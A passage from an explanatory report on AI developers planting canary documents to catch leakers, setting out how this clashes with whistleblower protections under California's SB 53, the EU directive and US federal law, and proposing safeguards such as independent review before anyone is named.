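3. They would let employees discuss risks publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
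4. They would not retaliate against employees who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

Canaries conflict most directly with the second and fourth commitments. A mark can reveal who sent an anonymous complaint, and a canary trap in safety documents is most likely to catch someone making the kind of disclosure the fourth commitment would protect. The signatories accepted that people who raise concerns should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily, so the letter doesn't cover someone who publishes a training recipe to make a point about safety.

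The Information reports that OpenAI has since removed a rule requiring departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested shares. OpenAI later updated its policy for handling whistleblower complaints, after Anthropic took similar steps. Both companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these protections could expose trade secrets. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group based in Berlin, asked AI companies to publish their policies, one replied with a cease-and-desist letter.

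### Which disclosures the law protects

A disclosure's legal protection depends on who makes it, what it concerns and who receives it. The table summarises the main rules.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | Federal US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Depends on the law, for example employees of federal contractors |
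| Subject | A specific and substantial public danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for frontier developers | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act | Mainly fraud, other breaches of law, and certain dangers to public health or safety |
| Recipient | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The employer or a public authority, and the public in some cases | Usually a government body or a manager |

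SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, is the most specific of these laws. Under its definition, a catastrophic risk must be able to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who works on training speed and sees a dangerous test result may fall outside the group the law protects. California's general whistleblower law may still protect that engineer, since it covers all employees, but it requires a suspected breach of the law.

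Neither California law generally protects a leak to a newspaper, and SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include outside safety organisations. If the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 passed information to such an organisation, they would probably need some other protection.

The EU directive is broader. It protects people who disclose publicly if they first reported to the authorities, who didn't take appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. But it mainly helps people who work for a company's European operations, so a researcher in San Francisco usually can't rely on it.

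Federal protection comes from several laws written for other purposes. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. Employees of federal contractors can report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to certain officials, and this protection may extend to employees of developers that sell models to the government. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. In 2025 senators introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would also protect people who report AI dangers and security weaknesses that break no existing law.

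### When a trap identifies a protected source

The legal risk of retaliation comes when a company acts on a canary's result, for example by dismissing the employee, withholding a bonus or moving them to worse work. Planting the canary is not in itself retaliation.

An employer accused of retaliation can often argue that it didn't know who made the disclosure, but a canary that identifies the source undermines that defence. Suppose a safety researcher sends the state attorney general a marked incident report, the company later sees a passage from it, and the security team matches the passage to the researcher's copy. If the company dismisses the researcher a week later, its records of the match will show that it knew who sent the report.

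Under SB 53, the researcher would have to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway for a legitimate reason. The EU directive is stricter towards employers in one respect. Once a person shows that they made a protected report and suffered harm, it presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

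A false match could also create liability. California's general whistleblower law forbids employers from retaliating against someone they merely believe has gone to the authorities. If the report had come from a colleague who borrowed the researcher's copy, the company might have retaliated unlawfully against someone who disclosed nothing.

If a canary contains an invented safety incident, an employee who believes it and reports it to the attorney general may have made a protected disclosure, because SB 53 requires only reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a serious danger. The company would then have to explain to the authorities why it kept false safety records, and they might reasonably doubt its genuine ones.

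Executives can be penalized for trying to identify a whistleblower even if the attempt fails. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, asked its security staff to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a recently hired executive. They didn't identify the author, but in 2018 British financial regulators fined Staley £642,430 over the attempt. The rules on bank executives don't apply to AI developers, but the case shows the risk of treating an anonymous complaint as a leak to trace.

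Some disclosures are only partly protected. An employee may send a regulator a report of a dangerous test along with the full training code, or send the same report to both a regulator and a newspaper. The company may have grounds to act on one part of the disclosure and not the other, but it can't tell which from a canary match.

### Safeguards

**General notice.** A company can tell its staff that it plants false records to detect theft and what happens after an alert. It should also say where it never plants them. CREST's *Phishing your staff* advises against secret phishing exercises because they make people feel under surveillance and see the security team as an enemy. In the interview with Jean, Thiel similarly recommends that employers make clear what they will and won't monitor.

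In Thiel's experiment, people who heard about the monitoring cheated more than people who heard nothing. This is limited evidence against giving notice, because the experiment couldn't show how employees react when they discover secret monitoring later, as they probably will at a company that pursues leakers. Employee representatives could also approve the rules without knowing the individual canaries. At the company that Schöps and colleagues studied, the works council approved the data collection in advance, but employees didn't know that the fake emails were coming.

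**Independent review before anyone is named.** The review could work as follows:

1. The alert system replaces the employee's name with a number.
2. A reviewer outside the security team and the employee's chain of command checks for harmless causes, such as backup software.
3. The reviewer asks whether the material concerns safety or possible lawbreaking, and whether it may have gone to a protected recipient.
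4. If a protected disclosure looks likely, the reviewer keeps the name from managers and takes legal advice.
5. Otherwise, the reviewer releases the name to a small group of investigators.

In the earlier example, the second step would clear 12 of the 15 innocent people whom decoys flag in a year, and their managers would never hear of it. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* also recommends that investigators consider evidence against their suspicion as well as for it, which the investigators in the Kelley case failed to do.

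The third step is the weakest. When an employee opens a decoy, the reviewer can't tell whether they meant to contact a regulator, a rival or nobody. A reviewer employed by the company may also find it hard to withhold a name from the chief executive. An outside lawyer or ombudsman with a fixed contract would be more independent, though the company would still choose and pay them.

Since most single alerts are false alarms, a company should have separate evidence before it accuses anyone. This protects innocent people but does little for whistleblowers. If an employee did send a report to the attorney general, more evidence only makes the company more certain who sent it, so that person's protection has to come from the review instead.

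A company should keep canaries out of its ethics hotline, its safety-incident system, messages to the board and anything it sends to regulators. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give the employees it covers an anonymous way to report dangers internally. A hidden mark that identified a reporting employee would defeat the purpose of that channel.

Even if the company plants no marks in the reporting channel itself, an employee may attach a marked document from an ordinary folder. The people who receive reports should therefore have no access to the list of marks, and the security team should have no access to the attachments. The company also has to adjust its data-loss software, because a filter that looks for planted phrases in uploads would flag an employee submitting evidence through a regulator's website. The company could exempt regulators' official addresses, which a thief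 would have little use for, and delete any record the filter had already made.

The drawback of this safeguard is that thieves who know incident reports never contain decoys can search them without triggering one. A company can reduce this risk by restricting who may read the most dangerous details, such as instructions for getting past a model's safeguards, and by keeping ordinary access logs under the reviewer's control.
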